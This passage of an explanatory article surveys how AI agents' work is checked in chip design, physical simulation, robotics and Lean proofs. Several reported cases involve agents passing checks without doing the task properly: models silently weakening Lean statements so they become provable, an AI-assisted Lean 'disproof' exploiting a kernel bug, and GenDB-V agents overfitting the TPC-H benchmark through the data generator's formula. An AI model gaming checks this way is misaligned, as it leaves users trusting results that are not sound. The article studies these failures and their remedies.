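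VerCore reached 1.48 GHz in timing analysis, slightly below the target, and its benchmark score is roughly that of a 2011 Intel Celeron. The agent worked without human help once it had the specification, but writing the specification took skill. Without the limit on cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. The agent used "many tens of billions of tokens", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*.

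One objection is that the models may have seen open-source RISC-V processors in training. Krishna and colleagues reject this as specious, but their second system is a better response. In 80 hours, it built VerTQ, an accelerator for TurboQuant, which compresses the data that a language model keeps about earlier text. Google had announced TurboQuant only weeks before, and Verkor knew of no existing hardware for it.

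*ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) went further in the physical checks. Its agent built a RISC-V processor with memory, a timer and connections to other devices. The design's first complete wiring had 82,385 design-rule violations, and seven rounds of rerouting reduced them to zero.

| | VerCore | VerTQ | ChipOmni's RISC-V system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 219-word specification and manuals | About a page of instructions, the TurboQuant paper and software for it | Written specification in three stages |
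| Length of run | 12 hours | About 80 hours | 16 sessions |
| Test of behaviour | Programs compared with Spike | Data from a real language model, compared with software | Simulation with a self-checking test program |
| Physical result | Layout at 1.48 GHz | Layout for an FPGA at 125 MHz | Layout at 25 MHz that passed timing, design-rule and layout-versus-schematic checks |
| Human help after the start | None | None with the design, though Verkor changed the speed target after the first version | None |
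| Manufactured | No | No, because an FPGA is a ready-made chip | No |

VerCore's layout uses a research model of a manufacturing process that no factory offers. daily.dev reports that Verkor tested VerCore only in simulation and planned a demonstration on an FPGA, a chip whose logic and wiring can be configured after manufacture. A design mistake costs far less on an FPGA than in a chip with fixed circuits. ChipOmni's system had an undemanding clock speed, since its slowest path left about 24 of the 40 nanoseconds in each cycle unused. Wang, Mao and colleagues acknowledge that only a manufactured chip could confirm that the design works and how fast it runs.

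Even so, agents need much less help than they did a year ago. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025), an agent built a similar processor, but engineers still guided it, especially in debugging and synthesis. Synopsys, a major supplier of chip design software, now plans to release seven specialised commercial agents by the end of 2026, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026).

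### Benchmarks

Benchmarks record failures as well as successes, unlike published designs, which are successes chosen for presentation. The best-known benchmark for hardware code is CVDP, a set of 783 expert-written problems introduced in *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025). At its launch, the best models solved at most 34% of the code-generation problems on the first attempt and were particularly weak at writing test programs. CVDP's problems are far longer than those in earlier benchmarks, which makes them closer to practical work, according to *ACE-RTL* (2026). But the 34% figure is a poor guide to today's agents. Some of the problems require an agent that can edit files and run tools, and *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) found no earlier study that had tested them with one.

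Newer benchmarks show that agents are still unreliable at complete designs. In October 2026, Nvidia and the startup ChipAgents released a benchmark on which the best agent, using Claude Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. In *IC-Atlas*, Wong (2026) had six agents take 33 specifications through to a layout. Across 396 runs, 25.0% of the final digital designs and 35.2% of the analog ones met all the requirements. Agents had trouble keeping a design valid while they improved it, because a change at one stage could cause a failure at another. They sometimes lost a working version or failed to repair a fault that a check had diagnosed.

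AIChipBench focuses on the RTL stage. Four agents built accelerators for small language models, and a separate evaluation accepted between 48% and 61% of their attempts. Wang, Li and colleagues also varied the feedback agents received after a failed test. When agents saw only the wrong outputs, the evaluation accepted 144 of 384 attempts. It accepted 208 when they also learned whether any stored value was wrong, and 295 when they learned which stored value went wrong first. The most detailed feedback cut the working time per accepted design from 13.4 hours to 6.5.

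### Incomplete test plans

A test plan lists the situations that engineers intend to simulate, and a fault that appears only in other situations can go unnoticed. AIChipBench measured coverage directly, using 48 designs with known defects. The tests available to agents rejected only three of them, while the full evaluation rejected 43.

Even the full evaluation missed many faults in the agents' own work. Wang, Li and colleagues ran 69 designs that it had accepted on 32 new sequences of words each. 45 of the designs made at least one mistake within the length that the original tests had covered. Only 9 of the 85 failed sequences differed from the original tests in their words alone. The others also involved delayed memory, a reset after the circuit had been in use, or a cache that already held data. The designs handled 96% of the sequences correctly, which is encouraging for a first version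 but far too low for a chip that a company can't repair.

More tests provide only limited assurance when the number of possible inputs is huge. Design Conductor 2.0 also built a circuit that adds and subtracts 32-bit decimal numbers, and tested it on 918,000 input pairs. This was about one in 20 trillion of the possible pairs, though the agent deliberately included difficult cases.

### Properties that are true but trivial

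A formal proof is of little use if the property would hold in almost any circuit. An 8-bit counter can't exceed 255, so engineers learn nothing about the design from a proof that it never does. A property can also be vacuous, if the situation it describes never arises. For example, the rule that every request gets an answer within ten cycles is true of a circuit that never receives a request. Engineers can detect this by having the checker look for a run that contains a request. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) uses such methods to assess properties written by AI.

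Another test is to insert faults into the circuit and see whether any property fails. Wang, Mao and colleagues did this with properties that ChipOmni wrote for 83 designs. A formal checker proved 57.8% of the properties, but together they caught only 18.3% of the inserted faults. Without ChipOmni, the underlying model's properties were proved almost as often (54.7%) but caught only 10.2% of the faults. An agent that tries only to get its properties proved could therefore raise its proof rate without finding many more bugs.

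### Slow checks and scarce training data

One full round of tests and synthesis on a mid-sized AIChipBench design took 162 minutes, so an agent with 12 hours could complete only four rounds. About a quarter of all attempts on the benchmark's main tasks ran out of time or another resource before the agent submitted anything. Larger designs can also exceed the tools' capacity. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) could use only part of one accelerator because open-source tools couldn't verify the whole design. Verkor's agent tested the VerTQ accelerator on texts of 64 tokens because it lacked servers, although such an accelerator might have to handle 32,000.

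Models have also seen much less hardware code than software, because companies keep most of their chip designs private. Krishna and colleagues suspect this is why the models in the first Design Conductor sometimes read Verilog as if it ran line by line, even though all parts of a circuit work at the same time. In one case, the agent expected a circuit to become faster because its code had fewer dependent lines. The agent eventually corrected such errors using timing reports, but each one took extra time and computation.

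Agents might get around the shortage by writing in a language they are better at. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026), agents designed accelerators either in RTL or in C++, which a tool then translated into RTL.

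## Physical simulation in science, engineering and robotics

A simulation of a bending beam or of the wind between two buildings is always approximate, because physical quantities vary continuously and a computer can calculate them at only a finite number of points. In contrast, every signal in a chip's logic is a 0 or a 1, so a simulation of it can match the design exactly.

A simulator needs a model, a numerical solver and a pass criterion to serve as a verifier. The model consists of the equations, the object's shape and materials, and the boundary conditions, which describe what happens at the object's edges. The solver finds an approximate solution to the equations, usually by dividing the object or the space around it into a mesh of small pieces. The pass criterion is a rule the solution must satisfy, such as a limit on how far a beam may bend.

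Engineers distinguish verification, which means checking that the solver solved the equations correctly, from validation, or checking that they were the right equations. Software can do much of the verification, but validation requires evidence about the real system.

### A footbridge that bends too little

Suppose an agent has to check a 10-metre footbridge beam whose ends simply rest on supports. The beam may sag by at most 20 millimetres when the bridge is full of people. Standard beam theory gives the sag in the middle as

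sag = 5wL⁴ / (384EI) if the ends can rotate

sag = wL⁴ / (384EI) if the ends are clamped

Here w is the load per metre, L is the length, E is the stiffness of the steel, and I depends on the shape of the beam's cross-section. If the first formula gives 40 millimetres, the second gives 8.

If an agent forgets to define a beam's supports, nothing holds the beam in place, so the equations have no unique solution and the solver normally stops with an error. But if the agent clamps the ends by mistake, the solver runs as usual and reports a sag of 8 millimetres. The beam passes the check, although the real one would sag by twice the limit.

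The usual numerical check doesn't expose this mistake. Engineers test a mesh by halving the size of its pieces and seeing how much the answer changes. With many methods, each halving cuts the error to about a quarter. The clamped beam might give 7.20, 7.80 and then 7.95 millimetres, which fits this pattern even though the solver is converging on the exact answer to the wrong problem.

A check based on physics would work better. A beam resting on supports can rotate freely at its ends, so the bending moment there must be zero. The clamped model gives a large moment there, which the agent could read from the output if it knew to look. Real supports resist rotation a little, so even the intended model is an idealisation. Measuring the sag of the finished bridge under a known load would show how accurate that model is.

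### Runs that finish and runs that are right

Agents are already good at repairing obvious failures. *PDE-Agents* (2026) describes a system that sets up finite element simulations, which divide an object into small elements. It succeeded on the first attempt in 85.4% of tasks, and in 97.8% after retries. Most of the remaining failures were also obvious, such as invalid combinations of boundary conditions, meshes too large for the computer's memory, and solutions that grew without limit.

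These rates are weak evidence that the answers were right. *VFEAgent* (2026), which covers trusses, frames and plates, counts a script as successful if the job completes and produces a readable output file, a standard the clamped footbridge would meet.

Three evaluations are more informative because they also checked the numerical results. *CFDLLMBench* (2025) tested agents on OpenFOAM, a widely used program for simulating fluid flow. In *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a general agent 30 tasks about wind around buildings. *MarkovSim* (2026) ran six finite element problems three times each.

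| Evaluation | Finished or complete | Numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CFDLLMBench, basic cases, best agent | Execution score of 0.836 | 34% of cases |
| Urban wind, general agent | 28 of 30 tasks | 6 of 30 tasks, at least in part |
| MarkovSim | 17 of 18 runs | 16 of 18 runs |

MarkovSim's two failures show both kinds of error. One run stopped without a result. The other reported a value that was off by −198%, so it had nearly the right size but the wrong sign.

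The low score on the wind tasks may partly reflect missing data. Qu and colleagues recalculated each reported figure from the agent's raw output and compared it with a reference, so an agent could lose these points by leaving out data even if its simulation was sound. The references were also OpenFOAM runs, so a match shows that the agent reproduced the experts' simulation, not that real wind would behave the same way.

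Qu and colleagues then added automatic checks and a model that reviewed the evidence. With the same underlying model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the number of tasks with numerical credit rose from 6 to 17, though each task ran only once per system, so chance could account for some of the gain. One task compared three simulations of air over heated ground. The agent's files passed every automatic check, but the reviewing model flagged that the heat entering at the ground didn't match the instructions. The agent corrected this boundary condition and reran all three simulations.

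Agents are getting better at simulating fluid flow but still struggle with harder cases. *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research* (2026) reports success on seven of 16 advanced OpenFOAM cases (43.8%), up from a previous best of four (25%). *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) found that OpenFOAM's detailed error logs helped agents locate faults, but that agents often had trouble with complicated shapes and their meshes. *EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark with separate scores for finishing the run, numerical soundness and the quantity the user asked for.

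### Agents that write the solver

The first of the engineers' two questions is harder to answer when an agent has written the solver. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tests models on 17 solver-writing tasks in structural mechanics and compares their programs' output with that of reference implementations. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program 87.1% of the time without running any code. Claude Opus 5, which could run and revise its code, had a 96.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance of succeeding in all three.

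Hamdi and colleagues examined why the agents submitted 249 wrong programs despite testing them first. Language models sorted the failures into overlapping categories. In 73.1% of cases, the tests covered too little, and in 70.3%, the agent relied on general properties that many wrong programs also have. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tested a three-dimensional solver only on a perfect cube, and the solver failed on a distorted mesh. In 28.5% of cases, the test contained the same mistake as the program.

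Results improved when GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs and Claude Fable 5.1 tested them without seeing the source code. The chance of three successes in a row was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable when each wrote programs alone without running them. With the roles reversed, Astra ran a test that moved every edge of an object by the same amount. The inside should have moved equally far, but one interior point did not, and Fable traced the fault to a wrong derivative.

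### Molecules and materials

Molecular dynamics simulates how atoms move under the forces between them. *MDGYM* (Kumar, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 simulation problems, such as calculating the pressure of a liquid or the stiffness of a metal. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenHands framework, solved 69% of the easy problems and 30% each of the medium and hard ones. Five students in the field worked through 50 of the simulations, and all 95 of their values agreed with the references, so the problem descriptions were clear enough for people to follow.

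Weaker models mostly failed early, with visible errors. Stronger models more often completed a simulation without raising an error but reported a wrong value, which accounted for 22% of Claude Opus 4.8's failures and 38% of GPT 5.5's. Some of these mistakes came after the simulation. When Kumar and colleagues gave two models correct simulation output for 50 problems and asked only for the final quantities, each model still got 28% of the problems wrong.

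The stronger models answered about 90% of the questions about molecular dynamics correctly, so missing knowledge explains little of this. They had trouble combining many choices into one consistent simulation. Models may also skip checks that chemists consider routine. *El Agente Gráfico* (2026) describes a simple agent that searched for a molecule's stable shape but never checked for imaginary vibration frequencies. The calculation finishes whether or not there are any, but an imaginary frequency means the molecule could lower its energy by changing shape, so the shape found is not stable.

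Agents built for the field can do much better. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), the pass rate on a heat conduction task rose from 42% to 95% when the developers added an annotator and a critic. But a language model graded the scripts, so a script that passed may still produce wrong values.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

An agent can also use a simulator to search for better designs, since most simulators return a number that can rank them. AlphaEvolve does this by evolving computer programs:

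1. A user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which runs any program and gives it a score.
2. A language model reads some earlier programs and proposes a changed version.
3. The evaluator scores the new version.
4. The system stores it, and later proposals build mainly on the programs with the best scores.

The program may describe a solution directly or search for one. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mostly uses search programs. The evaluator runs each one for a fixed time and scores the best solution it finds, so one proposal from the language model can lead to a huge number of trials that each take little compute.

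The best-known result in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers). The school method takes 64 multiplications, applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49, and the method AlphaEvolve found takes 48 and works for complex numbers. The saving grows with size, because each entry can itself be a block of a larger matrix. For n × n matrices, the number of multiplications grows as n to the power log₄ 48, or about 2.792, compared with 2.807 for Strassen's method. Other methods have lower exponents but are impractical. A program can confirm the new method by expanding the algebra, so this evaluator has no gap between simulation and reality.

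Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system improved a neural network for planning power flow through an electricity grid. The share of cases in which the network found a feasible plan rose from 14% to over 88%. AlphaEvolve also proposed quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs, which let Google run molecular simulations on its Willow quantum processor.

In AlphaEvolve, the language model proposes programs inside a search procedure that people designed. *AgentDiscover* (2026) lets an agent run the search itself, with only the scoring outside the agent's control. In its own recent work, Google DeepMind checks results more rigorously. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026), in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, describe teams of agents that improve quantum algorithms for fusion energy and chemistry. Radar Digital's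 *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026) reports the size of the largest efficiency gain and says that the agents proved the algorithms correct in Lean, so their correctness doesn't depend on a simulator.

### How a search finds a simulator's mistakes

A simulator's score for a design is the true quality plus an error. Choosing the highest score therefore favours both good designs and designs with large positive errors. If 1,000 designs are equally good, and the simulator's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%, the winner will on average look about 16% better than it is. An evolutionary search makes this worse, because it builds on the winner and can enlarge whatever produced the error.

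Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026), in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, used a Google system similar to AlphaEvolve to arrange solar panels on a flat roof to collect as much energy as possible in one day. The first search found designs about four times better than a flat panel, but some of the panels floated in the air. The simulator did not reject these designs because it calculated only light and shadow.

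They added a rule that every panel must connect to the ground through other panels, since the model's omission of this requirement had allowed floating panels. The next search produced overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimetre wide. The gaps between them were so small that, because of a flaw in the solver, the simulator failed to register solid surfaces and light passed through.

After further corrections, the best design collected 2.9% more energy than a human-designed open cube with the same panel area. The simulation covered only direct sunlight on a single June day in Boston, so the design may collect less energy than the cube over a full year.

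Simpler learning systems have done the same thing for years. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek. The hiders built forts, and the seekers learned to get past the walls by surfing on boxes, which the physics engine allowed by mistake. After the designers fixed one bug, the agents found others.

### Remedies

Brenner and colleagues ran the search, looked for impossible features in the winning designs, corrected the simulator and ran the search again. A coding agent did much of the inspection and wrote the corrections, with an expert's help. This method works well for obvious errors, such as floating panels, but less well for subtle errors in plausible designs. It can also take a long time. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the unstated constraints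 that would lead it to valid solutions.

Another remedy is to score the best designs with a second simulator that uses a different numerical method. The slivers would probably have scored badly in a program that calculated shadows differently. The floating panels would have passed again, because no optical simulator checks whether a structure can stand.

A search can also penalise uncertainty. If several versions of a model give a design an average score of μ with a standard deviation of σ, the search can rank designs by

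cautious score = μ − kσ

where k sets the strength of the penalty. With k = 2, a design that scores 110 ± 2 gets 106 and beats one that scores 120 ± 15, which gets 90. This discourages designs on which the models disagree, but it doesn't help when they are all wrong in the same way.

*DREAMS* (2025) describes a system of agents that run quantum-mechanical calculations on materials. Its average error was below 1% on a standard set of crystal sizes. The agents also studied where a carbon monoxide molecule attaches to a platinum surface, using an ensemble of related approximations to estimate the uncertainty. The results confirmed that, within this family of approximations, the molecule is most stable in a hollow between three platinum atoms. In experiments it sits on top of a single atom, a disagreement that has long puzzled chemists. The agents did the calculation as experts would, but the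 uncertainty estimate couldn't reveal an error shared by the whole family of approximations.

Only a physical test can confirm that a simulated design works in reality. A team can simulate thousands of designs, then build and test a few of the highest-scoring ones. These are the designs most likely to have exploited an error in the simulator, so their test results also show where it needs correction. The time and equipment required depend on the field. Testing a solar panel takes a day of sunshine, while some materials tests need an automated laboratory.

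### Robots trained in simulation

Robotics developers eventually have to test on a physical robot, because the aim is a robot that works. They often begin in simulation, where a robot can practise millions of times without breaking anything. Training produces a policy, a function that turns sensor readings into movements, and they then transfer the policy to hardware.

A policy can come to depend on details that are true only in the simulator. Suppose a robot lifts a 1-kilogram object between two fingers. If the friction coefficient is μ, each finger must press with a force of at least

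F = mg / (2μ)

When the friction coefficient μ is always 0.5 in training, the robot can succeed by pressing with 10 newtons. If the real value is 0.4, holding the object takes more than 12 newtons, so the robot drops it. Domain randomisation addresses this by changing the simulator's settings between practice runs. If μ varies from 0.3 to 0.7, a robot that can't sense the friction learns to press with at least 16 newtons. That force holds the object in every case but may crush a fragile one.

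More formally, training looks for the policy π with the best average performance J over settings ξ drawn from a distribution p:

maximise E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

Theory offers limited guarantees about how well a policy trained in simulation will transfer to a real robot. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026) notes that known bounds assume a finite number of possible actions, while most robots can vary their movements continuously. Randomisation also can't supply a physical effect that the simulator leaves out. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a four-legged robot from 2018 that could not walk in the real world with randomisation alone, so its developers had to improve the simulator's model of its motors. The same review covers a method that adjusts the simulator's settings until simulated movements match recorded real ones.

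Measured transfer rates vary a great deal. In *AffordSim* (2026), a robot had to put a banana on a plate after training only in simulation. The best of the tested policies, Pi 0.5, did as follows when the developers varied the banana's position over wider ranges:

| Range of positions in training | Simulated demonstrations | Successes in 10 real attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1 |
| 10 cm | 300 | 3 |
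| 15 cm | 675 | 4 |
| 20 cm | 1,200 | 5 |
| 30 cm | 2,700 | 4 |

Some variation seems clearly better than none, but the table doesn't show which range is best. The wider ranges came with more demonstrations, and a difference of one success in ten attempts could easily be chance.

Adding real data can help more. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey, describes an experiment in which average success across six real tasks rose from 45% to 83% when policies were trained on a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations. But success under calibrated conditions doesn't guarantee success in a new environment, according to the survey.

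A robot trained in simulation, without any real training data, can perform a narrow task very well if the simulator is suitable. *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Ultrasound Scanning* (2026) describes a simulator that reproduces raw ultrasound images and was used to train a robot to move a probe to four standard views. The real robot succeeded in 390 of 400 attempts, or 97.5%. If attempts are independent, that success rate gives about an 8% chance of completing 100 scans without a failure.

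## How wrong work passes a strong check

Wrong work can get past even a proof checker, which, unlike a physics simulator, doesn't approximate anything. The specification may be wrong, the checker may have a bug, the user may care about something the check doesn't cover, or the agent may find a way to pass without doing the task.

### A wrong specification

In the Xena post on machine-checked proofs, Buzzard shows an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean:

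∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers ℕ include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because Lean lets people write down false statements as long as they don't claim to have proved them.

A mistake in stating a theorem is more dangerous when it makes the theorem easier to prove than when it makes it unprovable, because the agent succeeds and the failure that would have exposed the mistake never happens. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made such a mistake with Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The faulty version replaces an exact equation with a subtraction. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3, which sum to 6, count as a solution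 for 20 and every larger even number. Six different kernels accepted the proof. Karazoupis then tested 999,998 even numbers, and 3 + 3 was the right sum for only one of them, 6.

Models also make such changes unprompted. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from the benchmark FaithformBench. A model had to translate a deliberately wrong step into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The model made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the wrong step became provable. Every specialised translation model tested on the benchmark made silent corrections like this, and the models that were best at translating correct statements did so most often.

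Compiling is weak evidence that a translation is right. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful. Nearly a third of the translations that compiled had the wrong meaning.

### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard proposes four questions to ask about Lean code, particularly if AI wrote it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a website's audit of its own proofs, applies all four:

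1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem as people state it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel agree?

The roughly 38 OpenAI papers whose Lean code doesn't state the main result fail the first question. One of them claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard has no reason to think that the other theorems would fail. But nobody has yet checked many of them against all four questions.

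Even reading a statement can take a lot of work. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on definitions of the groups it lists, and Mathlib lacks most of the 26 exceptional ones. The file with Axiom's statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which around 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the exceptional groups carefully.

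Buzzard considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of the Monster described some other group, for example, the real Monster would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. A definition that is too broad would be harder to notice, because extra groups in the list make the theorem easier to prove.

In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu automated several of these checks and applied them to the published proofs of three AI provers. Two of the provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B, had released 635 proofs of competition problems. None contained a `sorry`, and the only ones that used extra axioms were 11 that relied on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. But in one set of DeepSeek's problems, 15.2% of the Lean statements did not match the problem as stated in words. A program that compares the meaning of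 two texts produced this figure, so some individual judgements may be wrong, though experts had found a similar rate. The files released as proofs from the third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, contained only the problem statements, with a `sorry` in place of each proof.

Artificial Wasteland had similar results with the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. The newest version of Lean could not compile two of the files and listed an extra axiom for eight theorems whose code had not changed.

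Even when the Lean statement is faithful, the Lean proof may not follow the written one. A model translating a faulty argument may replace the bad step with one that works. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, report that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. The mismatch matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse part of it. It doesn't undermine the theorem, as long as the Lean statement is right, because the Lean proof doesn't depend on the written one.

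### Testing a specification

Simple cases expose many faulty specifications. Setting every variable to 0 refutes the misstatement of Fermat's theorem, and trying 20 in the faulty Goldbach statement shows that it accepts 3 and 3. For the claim about 3ˣ, a reviewer could ask for one value of x that meets the assumption. An agent can run tests like these, but someone who knows what the theorem should mean has to judge the results.

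A specification of existing software can also describe the wrong program. Tolmach and Klaus report a benchmark in which researchers asked Claude for a formal specification of Etcd, a data store that uses a published protocol called Raft to keep its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the one from the Raft paper's appendix, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. The leading AI models in that benchmark wrote specifications that scored close to 100% on syntax and around 46% on agreement with the real code.

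Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code with a program that follows fixed rules, as Aeneas does for SymCrypt. Correcting a mistake in one rule corrects every translation that used it. If the translated code can run, comparing it with the original program on random inputs also finds some translation mistakes with little effort.

### A faulty checker

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule: halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

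On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it, but it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that it exploited a missing check in the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, a statement that can never be true. Any statement follows from False, so someone could have used the same bug to "prove" any theorem. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

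Nanoda, an independent kernel for Lean written in Rust, had also accepted the disproof. Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel lacked, but it had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited both flaws. Nanoda's developer had fixed that bug about a week earlier, so only an older version accepted the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

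A second kernel protects very well against accidental errors, but much less well against someone searching for a proof that passes. If each of two kernels independently missed one wrong proof in 10,000, both would miss only one in 100 million. This calculation fails when someone is searching for bugs to exploit. A single proof can exploit one bug in the official kernel and a different one in the external checker (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026). The attacker then needs two bugs instead of one, which is a much smaller gain in protection than the calculation suggests.

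Kernels can also share an error because they share a design or code. Lean4lean, a third kernel, had the same bug as the official one because its developer adapted the faulty code from it. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more ways to prove False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found with the company's internal models. Nanoda also accepted one of these false proofs. Another exploited a fault in Lean's runtime, so it did not affect kernels that don't use the runtime.

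Proof assistants other than Lean have the same problem. People working with Claude have found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, for example.

All the Lean bugs required a deliberately constructed input, so they are very unlikely to affect a proof that a mathematician writes normally. They matter for proofs from untrusted sources, which include AI agents, since an agent that tries thousands of ways to get a proof accepted could find a bug without anyone intending it.

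### More kernels or smaller ones

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent kernels are worth the trouble. Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent kernel had detected an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. A second check also requires the proof assistant to store complete proofs, which takes a lot of memory. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either.

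Two days later, however, de Moura reported that Selsam had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find several other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This shows that a second kernel can catch errors in the first, but since these were deliberate tests, we still don't know whether one has ever stopped a wrong proof in normal use.

Paulson would instead make kernels smaller. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, and the July bug was in one of them. The proof assistants Isabelle and HOL Light start from a few basic principles and derive such data types as theorems outside the kernel, so a mistake in the derivation can't make the logic inconsistent. Paulson admits that deriving them is "like breaking rocks". Isabelle has also had soundness bugs, though few.

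The two approaches are compatible, and Lean's developers are pursuing several others. They have added the known exploits to a public test collection, and the public Comparator service now runs nanoda by default. Lean4lean's developer, Mario Carneiro, is working on a proof that the kernel follows the rules of Lean's logic. De Moura says this proof would have revealed the July bug when it reached the relevant part.

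### Correct everywhere, fast on the benchmark

A proof can be valid and its specification right, yet the user may care about something that neither covers. Lao and Trummer (2026), in *GenDB-V*, describe a system in which agents write database engines and prove them correct. In simplified form, the theorem for each type of query is

∀D, p: valid(D) ⇒ answer(D, p) ∈ allowed(D, p)

Here D is a database and p stands for the values in the query, such as a date or a price limit. The formula means that the engine returns a permitted answer on every valid database. It doesn't include time, but the agents also had to make the engines fast. They measured speed on particular databases, mainly one from TPC-H, a standard benchmark with 22 types of query.

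The first version of the paper reported engines 22 to 61 times faster than the established systems DuckDB and Umbra. Thomas Neumann, who leads Umbra's development, responded in Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026). On a smaller TPC-H database, the 22 queries read about 15 gigabytes. Neumann's computer can read 54 gigabytes per second from memory, so reading the data takes about 280 milliseconds. Umbra answers all the queries in about 540 milliseconds, which means an engine that reads the same data could be at most about twice as fast.

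Neumann found that the agents had avoided most of the reading by preparing data structures for individual queries while loading the database. For one query, they stored a list of suppliers sorted by account balance, which let the engine find the answer in 0.7 milliseconds.

The paper also reported a roughly threefold speedup without such preparation. That sounded more plausible, but here the agents had used their knowledge of the program that generates TPC-H's data. The program gives the i-th order the number

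k = 32⌊i/8⌋ + (i mod 8)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The agents reversed the formula to calculate where each order is stored:

row = 8⌊k/32⌋ + (k mod 32) − 1

For example, the tenth order has the number 34, and the second formula gives row 9, counting from 0. The engine goes straight to that row and checks whether it contains the right order. If it doesn't, the engine searches for the order by a very slow method. The answer is always correct, as the theorem requires, but the engine is fast only while the rows are where the generator put them. Neumann points out that deleting a single row could force the engine to use the slow method.

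Jiale Lao replied that GenDB-V is meant to build specialised engines for one customer's data and queries, so it is supposed to use knowledge of that data. But Lao agreed that exploiting an accident of the generator is unfair. The revised paper adds a step in which an agent builds databases that make its own code slow, then improves the code and the proofs. Lao and Trummer tested the results on these "attack" databases and on 29 others that no agent had seen. They counted a run as very slow if it hit the time limit, or if it took over a second and more than ten times as long as the fastest system.

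| System | Total time on the original database | Very slow runs on attack databases (of 750) | Very slow runs on unseen databases (of 5,060) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuckDB | 1,310 s | 45 | 26 |
| Umbra | 567 s | 21 | 22 |
| GenDB-V before the extra step | 165 s | 595 | 1,215 |
| GenDB-V after the extra step | 182 s | 0 | 0 |

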